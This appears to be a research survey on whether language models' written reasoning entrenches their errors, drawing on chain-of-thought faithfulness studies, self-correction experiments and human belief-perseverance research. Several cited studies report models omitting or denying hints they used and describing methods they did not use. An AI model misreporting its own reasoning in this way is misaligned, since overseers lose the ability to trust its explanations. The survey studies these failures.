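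Qwen recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving, the correct answer, in 10. The other 6 gave no clear recommendation. Long reasoning helped only slightly, with nine of the ten correct answers coming from the 105 runs that used it. In one run, the reasoning touched on the car's location ("if the car is already parked near the car wash, maybe...") but did not pursue it. Jo at first found a larger benefit from reasoning, but 31 of the runs had reached their token limit before giving an answer. Most of the benefit disappeared when Jo raised the limit.

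Giving the same wrong answer 194 times does not show that a model settled on the answer before reasoning. A model that misunderstands the question will give the same wrong answer just as consistently, as with the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues describe. Jo tried to score directly whether each response answered before reasoning, but dropped the measure because the scoring was unreliable.

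The evidence about whether the answer or its justification came first is from Qwen's internal activity. Jo used another model, trained to answer questions about such activity, to predict whether Qwen would recommend walking or driving. Just before Qwen committed to an answer, the reading was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% of readings from unrelated texts. It was also "walk" in five of the six runs that ended with "drive", which suggests that lengthy reasoning may occasionally overturn an early preference. Jo calls these results preliminary. Unrelated texts are also a weak comparison, because a question about a 100-metre trip might produce a reading of "walk" before Qwen had settled on an answer.

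### Explanations that leave out the real cause

Another way to test an explanation is to influence the answer and see whether the explanation mentions the influence. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. The best-known early example is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), which reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on new questions, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

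Chen, Benton and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), this time putting a hint that suggested an answer in the prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models denied seeing any hints while using them.

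An explanation that leaves out a hint the model used is not necessarily false, unlike one that denies using it. The hint could lead the model to consider one option first, and the argument it then finds for that option could help cause its answer, even though the argument is an incomplete explanation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and Barez and colleagues accept that hint-based tests can overstate the problem.

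Models that omit a misleading hint from the answer users see often still mention it in their hidden reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which such a hint influenced one of 12 open reasoning models. The model acknowledged the hint only in its hidden reasoning in 55.4% of these cases, and in neither the reasoning nor the answer in 11.8%. If an application drops the hidden reasoning between turns, a model that later reviews its answer will see its argument but not its acknowledgment of the hint, which could affect the review.

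Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found false explanations without planting any cues in the prompts. They asked 15 models factual comparisons in both directions, as one might ask whether Venice is north of Vladivostok and then the reverse. A model that answers "no" to both must be wrong about one of them. They used 4,834 such pairs of questions and sampled ten responses to each question. They counted a pair only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two directions and the errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that kind of question.

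In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared a river in India with a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered "no". When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents and again answered "no".

The share of inconsistent pairs ranged from 13.5% for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% (2 of 4,834) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Earlier versions of the study reported a range of 3.2–19.6%, which stricter filtering of ambiguous questions lowered. Differences in recall might explain some of the inconsistency, since different wordings can lead a model to recall different facts. Models often did cite different facts in the two directions, such as two release dates for the same film. But in a typical model,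 18% of the inconsistent pairs involved the same facts and a different argument, which a difference in recall can't explain.

Longer reasoning did not always help either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became slightly less consistent when Arcuschin and colleagues raised its thinking budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens. It gave at least one "unknown" response to 27.1% of the questions with the small budget and 6.5% with the large one. The researchers read the responses and found that, with the large budget, the model sometimes invented grounds for a "yes" or "no" on questions it had declined to answer with the small one.

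A model can also answer correctly but describe a method it didn't use. Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimates the sum, another works out its last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from human explanations but had to work out for itself how to add.

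Anthropic also found the model fitting its reasoning to a suggested answer. The problem required the cosine of a large number, which the model couldn't easily compute, and then multiplying by 5 as the last step. The user suggested that the final result was 4, so the model worked backwards to 0.8 and presented that as the cosine. When the problem needed only the square root of 0.64, the model's internal steps matched the ones it wrote.

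### False explanations and entrenched errors

A false explanation does not necessarily make an error harder to correct, because the answer it supports may be right. Claude 3.5 Haiku falsely described carrying the 1, but its answer was correct. Arcuschin and colleagues found similar cases in hard competition maths, where they looked only at correct answers. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example, claimed to have made a "careful examination of the constraints", and declared that no other solutions existed. In a separate conversation, the same model judged that step to be clearly invalid.

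An explanation that accurately records how a model made an error could also entrench that error, by misleading the model when it checks its work. None of these experiments measured entrenchment, because none had a model reconsider the same wrong answer with and without its explanation.

False support might even make some errors easier to find. If an answer says "9,677 is not prime" and gives "13 × 745" as the reason, a reviewer can check the multiplication instead of having to work through the original question again. GPT-4 rejected most of its false factorizations when it saw them alone. In a review, it might also have rejected them, or it might have missed them because they appeared next to its answer.

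But elaboration can also make an error harder to detect. *The Hallucination Snowball* tracks 346 false figures that experimenters injected into a financial analysis written by four AI agents in sequence. A raw number became part of a calculation, then a narrative, then an approved conclusion. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the errors after the first stage and 50.9% after the last. This drop does not measure entrenchment, because the text changed in form as well as length, and the experiment did not test a model's attachment to its own answer.

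Cox and colleagues have more direct evidence that written reasons can influence a model's answer even when the model doesn't need them to reach it. On the questions about anachronisms, the models seldom changed their answers when the experimenters replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. But when they replaced it with reasoning for the opposite answer, every model switched more than half the time. All the original answers were right, so the experiment shows that bad reasons can make a model abandon a correct answer. Bad reasons could probably also make a model keep a wrong answer, but that would need a separate test.

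Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, come closest to such a test. They took questions about images that Qwen2.5-VL 7B had answered wrongly and measured the model's preference among the options at five points in its reasoning. In 33.8% of the errors, the wrong option had taken a permanent lead by the halfway point. At the end, the image still supported the right option more than the wrong one. Replacing it with a blank, blurred or unrelated picture lowered the right option's probability by 0.074 on average and the wrong option's by only 0.015.

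Pan and colleagues then left the reasoning unchanged but, as the model wrote its final answer, shifted some of its attention from the text supporting its chosen answer to the relevant parts of the image. Depending on the benchmark, this corrected 7.2% to 17.8% of the wrong answers and made 1.4% to 3.4% of the right ones wrong. The model could therefore correct at least some of its errors with the faulty reasoning still in its context, once that reasoning had less influence. But because the method strengthens the influence of the image while weakening that of the text, the experiment can't show how much the reasoning alone had kept the model from correcting those answers.

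## Does further reflection overturn a wrong answer or confirm it?

Reasoning models check their own work unprompted. After reaching an answer, they often write "Wait" or "Let me verify" and go over the problem again before giving a final reply. The first answer and the argument for it stay in the context, so if justifications entrench errors, the effect should appear during this checking. Tsui found that reasoning models readily correct errors that an experimenter has planted in their text, but their own errors may be harder for them to correct.

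### Reflection after the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often this extra reasoning changes an answer. They collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight open reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. Another model marked every line that stated a candidate answer, and the researchers counted the text between consecutive candidates as a reflection. More than 90% of reflections confirmed the answer that came before them. In most cases, under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

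These percentages understate how useful reflection was. Most first answers were right, so reflection often had nothing to correct. The models also reflected several times on each problem, which adds to the count of confirmations. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, gets 80 right at first, and reflects five times on every problem. If it fixes three of its 20 errors, only 0.6% of its 500 reflections correct an answer, but it fixes 15% of its errors.

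For entrenchment, the share of wrong first answers that the model goes on to fix is the more telling figure. The accuracy of the first and final answers gives a lower bound for it:

$$\text{net share of errors fixed} = \frac{\text{final accuracy} - \text{first accuracy}}{1 - \text{first accuracy}}$$

Across the eight models, reflection raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, equivalent to correcting a net 7% to 19% of the errors. The share is net because right answers that the model changed to wrong ones are subtracted from the errors it corrected. The table gives the figures for the model that gained most and for the largest model. AIME and AMC are American school maths competitions.

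| Problem set | Qwen3 8B, first → final | Net errors fixed | DeepSeek R1 (May 2025), first → final | Net errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% → 82.1% | 2% | 89.6% → 90.0% | 4% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% → 70.8% | 9% | 85.8% → 86.2% | 3% |
| AMC | 91.6% → 92.8% | 14% | 96.4% → 95.8% | none |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% → 80.3% | 28% | 78.4% → 82.6% | 19% |
| Math500 | 92.2% → 97.4% | 67% | 95.2% → 98.4% | 67% |
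| Average | 81.2% → 84.7% | 19% | 89.1% → 90.6% | 14% |

On Math500, the easiest set, both models fixed about two-thirds of their errors, while on AIME 2024 they fixed almost none. The models probably lack the ability to fix the errors that remain on hard problems. The Math500 figure may be too high. If the extractor mistook an intermediate result for a candidate answer, the model would seem to have made an error and then corrected it. Human checkers judged about 6% of a sample of extractions to be faulty, which is close to the 7.8% of Qwen's first answers on Math500 that counted as wrong.

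Kang and colleagues found that final answers were more accurate than first answers in 35 of the 40 combinations of model and problem set, and less accurate in only three. Stopping Qwen3 8B at its first answer saved 30% of its tokens but lowered its accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means about a quarter more errors. *FoE* (2026) treats a model's first solution as its best, because later reasoning can reuse and amplify faulty material from earlier in the same context. Kang and colleagues' results don't support that as a general rule for accuracy.

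They also tried to teach models to reflect better. They fine-tuned two ordinary models on solutions to the same problems, varying the share of solutions in which a right answer replaced a wrong one from 0% to 100%. Changing the share made no difference, and the next candidate after a wrong answer was right about 4% to 6% of the time throughout. Training on solutions with more reflections did raise accuracy by about 4 points, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models, which suggests that reasoning models do better mostly because their first answers are better, and much less because they correct themselves on reflection.

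None of this establishes entrenchment, because the study never had a model solve a problem again without seeing its first answer. Seeing that answer may not have made the model any less likely to reach the right one.

### What the checks contain

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked at what reasoning models write when they check an answer. They sorted 277,534 steps of DeepSeek R1's mathematical reasoning into 17 types, such as deducing, guessing, monitoring for errors and finding the cause of a failure. Experts labelled some of the steps and a language model labelled the rest.

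Most of the checks that DeepSeek R1 and QwQ made after giving an answer repeated the earlier reasoning and found nothing new. DeepSeek R1's checks fixed five wrong answers, and in all five cases the only thing wrong was the format. QwQ's checks fixed no errors and spoiled three right answers. (Some of the fixes on Math500 may likewise have been matters of format.)

DeepSeek R1 sometimes found the cause of a problem. In a geometry question, it noticed that the coordinates in the diagram's code gave a triangle an area of 81, although the question said that one part of that triangle had an area of 288. It realized that the diagram was not to scale and started over. More often, it restarted without identifying what had gone wrong, or accepted a claim on weak evidence. While counting the ways to fill a three-by-nine grid under Sudoku rules, it accepted a formula "for now" based on "references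 I found". Eight steps later, it justified a wrong answer by citing its recollection of those references and the time it had spent.

The researchers then tried to improve the checks. They took 62 cases in which DeepSeek R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer and cut off the reasoning just after that answer first appeared. They then instructed the model to look for the cause of the failure, consider what would have happened under other choices, and adjust its strategy, with examples of each step. The models corrected 43 of the 62 errors.

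The faulty reasoning was still in the context, so it had not made those 43 errors impossible to correct. It is less clear how much the instructions helped, because Chen and colleagues did not compare them with a fresh attempt or a second ordinary check, either of which might have fixed some of the errors. Asking a model what caused a failure may also reveal that its answer was wrong. And because all 62 answers were wrong to begin with, the experiment can't show how many right answers the same instructions would turn into wrong ones. Without such instructions, the newer MiniMax-M2 seemed to monitor its own reasoning more effectively than DeepSeek R1.

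### Mistakes in the first step

If a model's own text makes it stick to an error, a mistake at the start should be especially harmful, because everything else follows it. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, defined a model's first step as everything it wrote before the word "Alternatively", which often marks a change of approach. They had the model answer competition maths problems from that step alone, and compared that answer with the one it reached after its full reasoning.

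The final answer was right about 40 percentage points less often when the first step's answer was wrong than when it was right. Difficulty could explain part of this gap, since models tend to get both answers wrong on hard problems. Among problems of similar difficulty, the gap was still 33 to 43 points, but the difficulty groups were broad, so difficulty may still explain some of it.

To test for cause and effect, Liao and colleagues took a model's summary of a correct solution and placed it at the start of a new chain of thought. In one version, they removed the sentences that stated the final answer. In the other, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 was right 94.8% of the time with the accurate summary and 28.5% with the altered one. Qwen3 8B fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

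Those drops overstate the harm from the altered summary, because part of each gap comes from the accurate summary, which nearly gives away the solution. The DeepSeek model also barely reconsidered, writing only about 1,100 more tokens after the altered summary. Qwen3 8B wrote about 8,100 and recovered more often.

A fairer comparison gave smaller effects. The researchers assembled 53 hard problems, each with a wrong first step written by the small DeepSeek model, and inserted that step into the reasoning of eight open models as if it were their own. Most of the models scored 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower than when they saw the problem alone, a difference of two to six answers. The researchers had kept only first steps from which two of the smaller models failed to recover, which made a drop more likely. Even so, Qwen3 235B, the most accurate of the eight, scored 47.2% whether or not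 it started from the mistake.

### The same error before and after reasoning

A model can also repeat a wrong answer that it has not yet argued for. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao measured how often models repeated a wrong direct answer after full reasoning. They used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; MuSR, which requires inferences from stories; and DetectBench, which tests whether a model can find and combine clues in a text.

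| Questions | Qwen3 8B, wrong at first | Same error after reasoning | Qwen3-Next 80B, wrong at first | Same error after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 52.3% | 26.2% | 41.4% | 32.4% |
| MuSR | 42.0% | 61.9% | 37.5% | 58.7% |
| DetectBench | 43.5% | 35.5% | 39.1% | 34.9% |

Errors seem to persist far more on MuSR than on MMLU-Pro, but the two benchmarks differ in how many answer options they give. An MMLU-Pro question can have ten options, so a model that remains wrong has nine wrong answers to choose from. MuSR's questions about assigning people to tasks have three options, so it has only two.

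The paper's other figures allow a rough comparison with chance. Qwen3 8B first got 183 of 350 MMLU-Pro questions wrong. After reasoning, it got 100 wrong, including 48 on which it repeated its original wrong answer. So of the initial errors that stayed wrong, at least 48% repeated the original answer, compared with 11% if the model had chosen randomly among the nine wrong options. On MuSR, it got 80 wrong after reasoning and repeated its original answer on 52 of them, so the share is at least 65%, compared with 50% for a random choice between two wrong options. Relative to chance, errors persisted more strongly on MMLU-Pro, even though reasoning corrected many more of them there. On MuSR, reasoning raised accuracy only from 58% to 60%.

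Some of this persistence may come from self-consistent errors, which the model repeats whether or not it sees its first answer. The paper does not make clear whether the model could still see its direct answer when it reasoned. If it could not, these figures measure repetition rather than entrenchment.

Shen and Yao also looked at 43 MuSR questions and 61 MMLU-Pro questions where the answer Qwen3 8B favoured midway differed from its final answer. They showed the model both answers without saying which came first, and asked it to choose. It picked the later answer 97.7% of the time on MuSR and 95.1% on MMLU-Pro. In 18 of the MuSR cases, only the earlier answer was right, and the model never chose it. On MMLU-Pro, it chose the earlier answer in 1 of 15 such cases. Its average confidence in its wrong choices rounded to 100%.

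This could look like loyalty to its own conclusion, but other models made the same choice. A panel of three, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o mini, read the full reasoning behind both candidates and chose the later answer more than 90% of the time on both sets. When the panel saw summaries of roughly equal length, the figure fell to 69.8% on MuSR and 61.7% on MMLU-Pro. Most of the preference therefore came from how much text supported each answer, or from how finished it looked. In one example, a puzzle about lowering a royal family from a tower in baskets, the earlier reasoning breaks off while the model is still asking itself where the cannonball goes. A reader has some excuse for preferring the version that reaches an end. (Shen and Yao's own remedy is a panel of models that solve the question without seeing either answer.)

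So a longer argument for an answer can persuade a reader regardless of who wrote it. In this experiment, however, the longer argument supported the revised answer, and the model had already given up its earlier one.

### A second attempt with a wrong draft in view

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same problems with and without a wrong solution in the prompt, a comparison that most of these studies lack. They tested 11 models on eight tasks covering maths, science, general knowledge, code and a number puzzle, but tested the proprietary models only on maths.

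The wrong solutions, or drafts, came from whichever three open models did best on each task. The researchers removed the hidden reasoning and kept the written solution. They used only problems that those three models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, which excludes questions too hard for them to solve. They prompted the model to check the draft step by step, give a verdict on it, and then write a correct solution.

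On most tasks, one wrong draft lowered the open models' accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points or more. The table shows two of the maths sets, with 10 problems from AIME 2024 and 13 from AIME 2025. Each model attempted every problem 16 times.

| Model | AIME 2024, no draft | One wrong draft | AIME 2025, no draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 94.2% | 90.4% |
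| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Nemotron 32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 78.4% | 61.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 66.8% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 51.9% | 18.8% |

GPT-5's loss on AIME 2024 is one attempt out of 160. Averaged over four maths sets, GPT-5 lost about 3 points and Gemini 3 Pro about 2. Both models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. But the test was easier for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro than for the other models tested, because the drafts came from weaker models whose mistakes they could probably spot. Drafts containing their own mistakes might have misled them more.

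GPT-OSS-20B's score fell the most, partly because of the prompt. On problems from HMMT 2025, another maths competition, it scored 58.6% with no draft and 20.5% with a wrong draft that it was told to check first. Without the instruction to check, it scored 42.3% with a wrong draft, so the instruction lowered its score more than the draft did. Nemotron 32B, by contrast, did better on hard science questions when it was told to check the draft (49.4%) than when it was not (39.4%).

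Other models wrote all the drafts that misled GPT-OSS-20B in these tests, and the drafts appeared in the prompt rather than in its own message, so ownership can't explain these losses. A wrong solution can therefore pull a model towards an error without looking like the model's own work. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, because every draft contained both an answer and the steps leading to it, and no condition gave the answer alone.

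*Pigeonholing* (2026) found that models were similarly drawn to wrong answers that a user or the model itself had given earlier in the conversation. Seven open models answered graduate-level science questions with four options each. More than 75% of their wrong choices repeated a mistake already in the context. If the context contains one wrong option, picking at random among the three wrong options would repeat it a third of the time, although a model that already leaned towards that option would repeat it more often. Seeing an answer, even a wrong one, also made the models more confident, in that their probabilities became more concentrated.

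### How closely new solutions follow the draft

A wrong draft might lower a model's accuracy because the model copies it or because it distracts the model. To test for copying, Cheng and colleagues measured how much new solutions resembled the draft in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers.

Any solution to the puzzle can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and an operation at each fork. The distance between two trees is the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other, where each change adds, removes or relabels a tip or fork. For example, with the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6, a draft might propose (6 × 4) + (3 − 2), which makes 25 instead of 24. One correct solution, (6 × 4) × (3 − 2), is at distance 1 because only the plus sign changes. Another, 3 × (6 + 4 − 2), has a different structure and is further away.

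When models were shown a wrong draft, their solutions were closer to it, on average, than the solutions they wrote without it. This was still true after the researchers removed a line from the prompt that let the model reuse sound ideas from the draft. Staying close to the draft is not always a mistake, as the example shows, but here it came with worse results. Qwen3 32B solved 78.5% of the puzzles with no draft, 43.4% with one wrong draft and 25.5% with two.

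The researchers conclude that models inherit the structure of the faulty reasoning. The puzzle can't quite establish that, because its answer is the arithmetic expression itself, so reusing the draft's answer would look the same as following its reasoning.

### When the model knows the draft is wrong

One might expect the effect to vanish once the model knows that the draft is wrong. Cheng and colleagues tested this in two ways. They added repeated warnings to the prompt that the draft's answer was incorrect and that the model must not copy it. Separately, they went back to the original runs and picked out the attempts in which the model had itself judged the draft to be wrong. These are the results on 21 problems from HMMT 2025:

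| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft, labelled as wrong | Wrong draft, model judged it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 27.1% | 33.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| Nemotron 32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 77.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 42.9% | 51.4% |

The warning helped three of these four models, but none returned to its score without a draft. GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the warning than without it. Elsewhere the warning removed most of the damage. In the Game of 24, GPT-OSS-20B scored 78.3% with no draft, 41.6% with a wrong draft and 74.4% with a wrong draft and the warning. Even with the warning, its solutions resembled the draft more than solutions written without a draft did.

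On general-knowledge questions with four options, several models scored higher when given a draft labelled as wrong than when given no draft. Nemotron 32B, for example, rose from 67.2% to 80.3%. The researchers attribute this to the questions needing more knowledge than reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the label rules out one of the four options.

The last column of the table is more relevant to self-correction, since nobody told the model that the draft was wrong. Three of the four models did at least as well after rejecting the draft as they did without one. This suggests that much of their loss came from failing to notice the error, and that the draft often stopped affecting their answers once they noticed it. The comparison is biased in the models' favour, though, because a model is more likely to reject a wrong draft on problems it can solve. GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its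 unaided score even in these favourable cases, so its rejected drafts probably still influenced it.

### Repeated refinement and attempts to clean the context

In the main tests, the drafts often came from another model. To test a model on its own drafts, the researchers had GPT-OSS-20B solve problems from scratch and then put each solution, right or wrong, in the prompt for the next attempt. Accuracy declined gradually over the rounds. When the model instead solved each problem several times independently and the researchers took the most common answer, accuracy rose steadily with the number of attempts.

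This is a practical argument against feeding a model its earlier attempts, at least for GPT-OSS-20B, which wrong drafts hurt more than they hurt most models. It is weaker evidence of entrenchment, because majority voting can beat a typical attempt even if drafts do no harm. It will do so when the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

The team also tried to clean the context before the next attempt. In one method, the model revised the draft first. In the other, it wrote a general strategy for the problem without looking at the draft, then used the strategy to filter out all but the correct and useful steps. The final attempt in both cases left out the instruction to check the draft, so the fair comparison is with a wrong draft and no such instruction:

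| Model and task | No draft | Wrong draft | Revised draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 42.3% | 62.2% | 45.8% |
| Nemotron 32B, HMMT 2025 | 80.4% | 67.6% | 74.4% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3 32B, science | 57.6% | 22.7% | 27.0% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3 32B, code | 75.8% | 54.0% | 65.4% | 62.9% |

Filtering worked particularly well on the science questions, perhaps because the model formed its strategy before the draft could influence it. Neither method restored the original score in every case. Both methods at least double the computation. The extra passes also give the model more chances to solve the problem, which may be why some scores were higher than with no draft.

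The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 drafts, half of them right and half wrong, to reuse a draft it judged correct and start afresh when it found an error. After this training, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems with a wrong draft in view rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it had scored with no draft. On the other three maths sets, it gained only 2 to 7 points. The training also made the model worse at using correct drafts.

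## Does explaining a belief strengthen it in people?

Psychologists have asked some people, but not others, to explain a belief, then measured how firmly each group held it. Most of the model studies lack this comparison. The effect seems to depend on whether people already held the belief and on what kind of explanation they give.

### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave Stanford students two invented case studies, one of a successful firefighter and one of a failure. Each included the firefighter's answers to a test of willingness to take risks. Half the students read that the successful firefighter had chosen the risky options and the failure the cautious ones. The other half read the reverse, so the two groups drew opposite conclusions about whether risk-takers make better firefighters.

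In the second of two experiments, some students then wrote an explanation of the link they had found. Those who had seen risk-taking go with success might describe a firefighter braving a burning building to save the people inside, while those who had seen the opposite might describe a reckless trainee who endangers everyone. The experimenters told these students, and a second group who had written nothing, that the cases were fictitious. A third group wrote nothing and was not told this. Finally, all the students anonymously gave their beliefs about real firefighters.

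Once the students knew the cases were invented, the two halves should have given similar answers, because risk-taking can't both help and harm a firefighter's chances overall. The table shows the differences that remained on three measures, calculated from the group averages.

| Gap between students shown opposite links | Cases not withdrawn, no explanation | Cases withdrawn, explanation | Cases withdrawn, no explanation |
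|---|---|---|---|
| Expected risky choices, successful minus failed firefighters (points) | 111.4 | 74.3 | 53.5 |
| The same, on five new test questions (points) | 80.6 | 67.6 | 36.0 |
| Predictions about four new trainees (scale from −4 to 4) | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

After learning that the cases were invented, students who had written an explanation still showed a gap 67% to 84% as large as the gap among students who never learned this. For students who hadn't written an explanation, the figure was 15% to 48%. The difference was statistically significant for the three measures combined, but not for the first measure alone. Each average comes from only ten students.

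This experiment is about as close as the human research comes to the entrenchment measure *E*, because it compares how well a belief survives with and without a written explanation. But the experimenters had planted the belief, like an injected error, and no group both explained the link and still believed the cases were real. Explaining may therefore have strengthened the belief from the start or helped it survive the loss of its evidence, and either effect would count as entrenchment.

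On the first measure, the whole difference came from students who had seen data linking risk-taking to failure. In the first experiment, students who had seen no data tended to expect successful firefighters to take more risks. Explaining may matter most for beliefs that people wouldn't have reached on their own, although groups of ten are too small to establish that.

The kind of explanation also seemed to matter. In the first experiment, students who gave a general reason why risk-taking should help or harm a firefighter held on to the belief more than those who restated what the two cases showed. The second experiment found the same tendency, but it was too weak to rule out chance. Anderson and colleagues argue that once someone has thought of a causal story, it no longer depends on the data that prompted it. For example, a scientist who has worked out why early humans might have lived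 in some region will still find the explanation plausible after the fossils turn out to be worthless. That isn't always irrational, since the scientist may have thought of something true.

### Explaining and imagining

In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed experiments in which people explained or imagined a possibility, and concluded that explaining it, or merely imagining it, makes people more confident that it is true. Tešić and Hahn also describe the effect of explanation as a consistent finding.

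Koehler proposes that people do the task by temporarily assuming that the hypothesis is true and asking how well it would account for the evidence. This changes what information they look for and how they weigh it, at the expense of alternative hypotheses. On this view, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should raise their confidence in it, whether or not they write down any reasons.

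Vladivostok is further south than Venice, but its climate is much harsher than its latitude would suggest. Someone who explains why Vladivostok is further north sees that this idea fits very well with its frozen harbours and bitter winters. But they don't consider that those winters also fit with Vladivostok being further south. The model in the earlier example of Bayes' rule makes the same mistake when it doesn't account for how easily it can argue for wrong answers.

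Writing may also have an effect apart from the reasons themselves. In an experiment on analogies, people judged how well pairs of stories matched. Those who wrote reasons for their judgements and those who only wrote down what they remembered of the stories both rated the matches as sounder than a control group did. But giving reasons also made people worse at distinguishing real analogies from superficial resemblances.

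### Reasons for and against an answer

Self-correction starts after the model has chosen an answer. In the closest human experiment, asking people for reasons after they had chosen an answer changed very little. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, asked people two-option general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. People chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right, from 50% to 100%.

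In the first experiment, people answered ten questions in this way, then ten more for which they listed every reason they could think of for and against each option before choosing. In the second experiment, people chose first and then wrote one reason supporting their choice, one reason contradicting it, or one of each. Everyone also answered a set of questions without giving reasons, so each row of the table compares the same people without and with reasons. The calibration score is similar to expected calibration error but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, and a score of zero is perfect.

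| Reasons written | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons, for and against both options | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7% | 9.1 → 2.8 | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| One supporting | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One contradicting | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

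Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference. Koriat and colleagues suggest that people already think of supporting reasons when they judge how likely they are to be right, so the instruction only had them write down what was in their heads anyway. Contradicting reasons came less naturally. Eleven of the 66 people asked for them wrote only or mostly supporting ones, and the researchers left those people out of the main analysis. (Including them did not change the conclusion.)

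In the second experiment, only writing a contradicting reason improved calibration significantly. But the calibration score improved by the same 0.006 in the group that wrote both a supporting and a contradicting reason, so the evidence that a contradicting reason works better alone is weak. The much larger improvement in the first experiment came mostly from better answers, since accuracy rose by 4.0 points while confidence fell by only 2.3.

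In the first experiment, people also rated the strength of each reason they listed. Their confidence rose with the total strength of the reasons for the option they chose (a correlation of 0.56), but it was unrelated to the strength of the reasons they had listed against that option (0.00) or for the one they rejected (0.03).

These results need not contradict Koehler's. The firefighter students had to explain a rule that experimenters had just led them to. Someone who has chosen "ancient Rome" has already treated it as true, so explaining the choice adds little. If that is right, people may entrench an answer by choosing it and thinking of reasons for it, which they do whether or not anyone asks them to write the reasons down.

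A related remedy is to consider the opposite. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies of whether it deters murder, one for each side. People normally find the study that agrees with them more convincing and come away with stronger views. Telling participants to be as objective as possible did not help. The bias disappeared when they had to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had pointed the other way.

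That instruction addresses the half of the comparison that, in Koehler's account, people leave out. It also fits Anderson and New's proposal in *Argument availability as a mediator of social theory perseverance* that the strength of a belief may depend on which causal arguments come to mind most easily. General advice to be fair doesn't bring new arguments to mind.

### Explaining how something works

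Explaining step by step how something works often makes people less sure that they understand it. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) had people rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, people first learned what shallow, partial and deep understanding look like on a seven-point scale, and then rated 48 items. For four of those items, they wrote a step-by-step account in which each step had to cause the next, and afterward they rated their understanding lower than before.

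Rozenblit and Keil used the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand causal mechanisms. People overestimated this understanding more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Writing out a mechanism is usually thought to reduce the overconfidence by forcing people to notice the steps they can't fill in.

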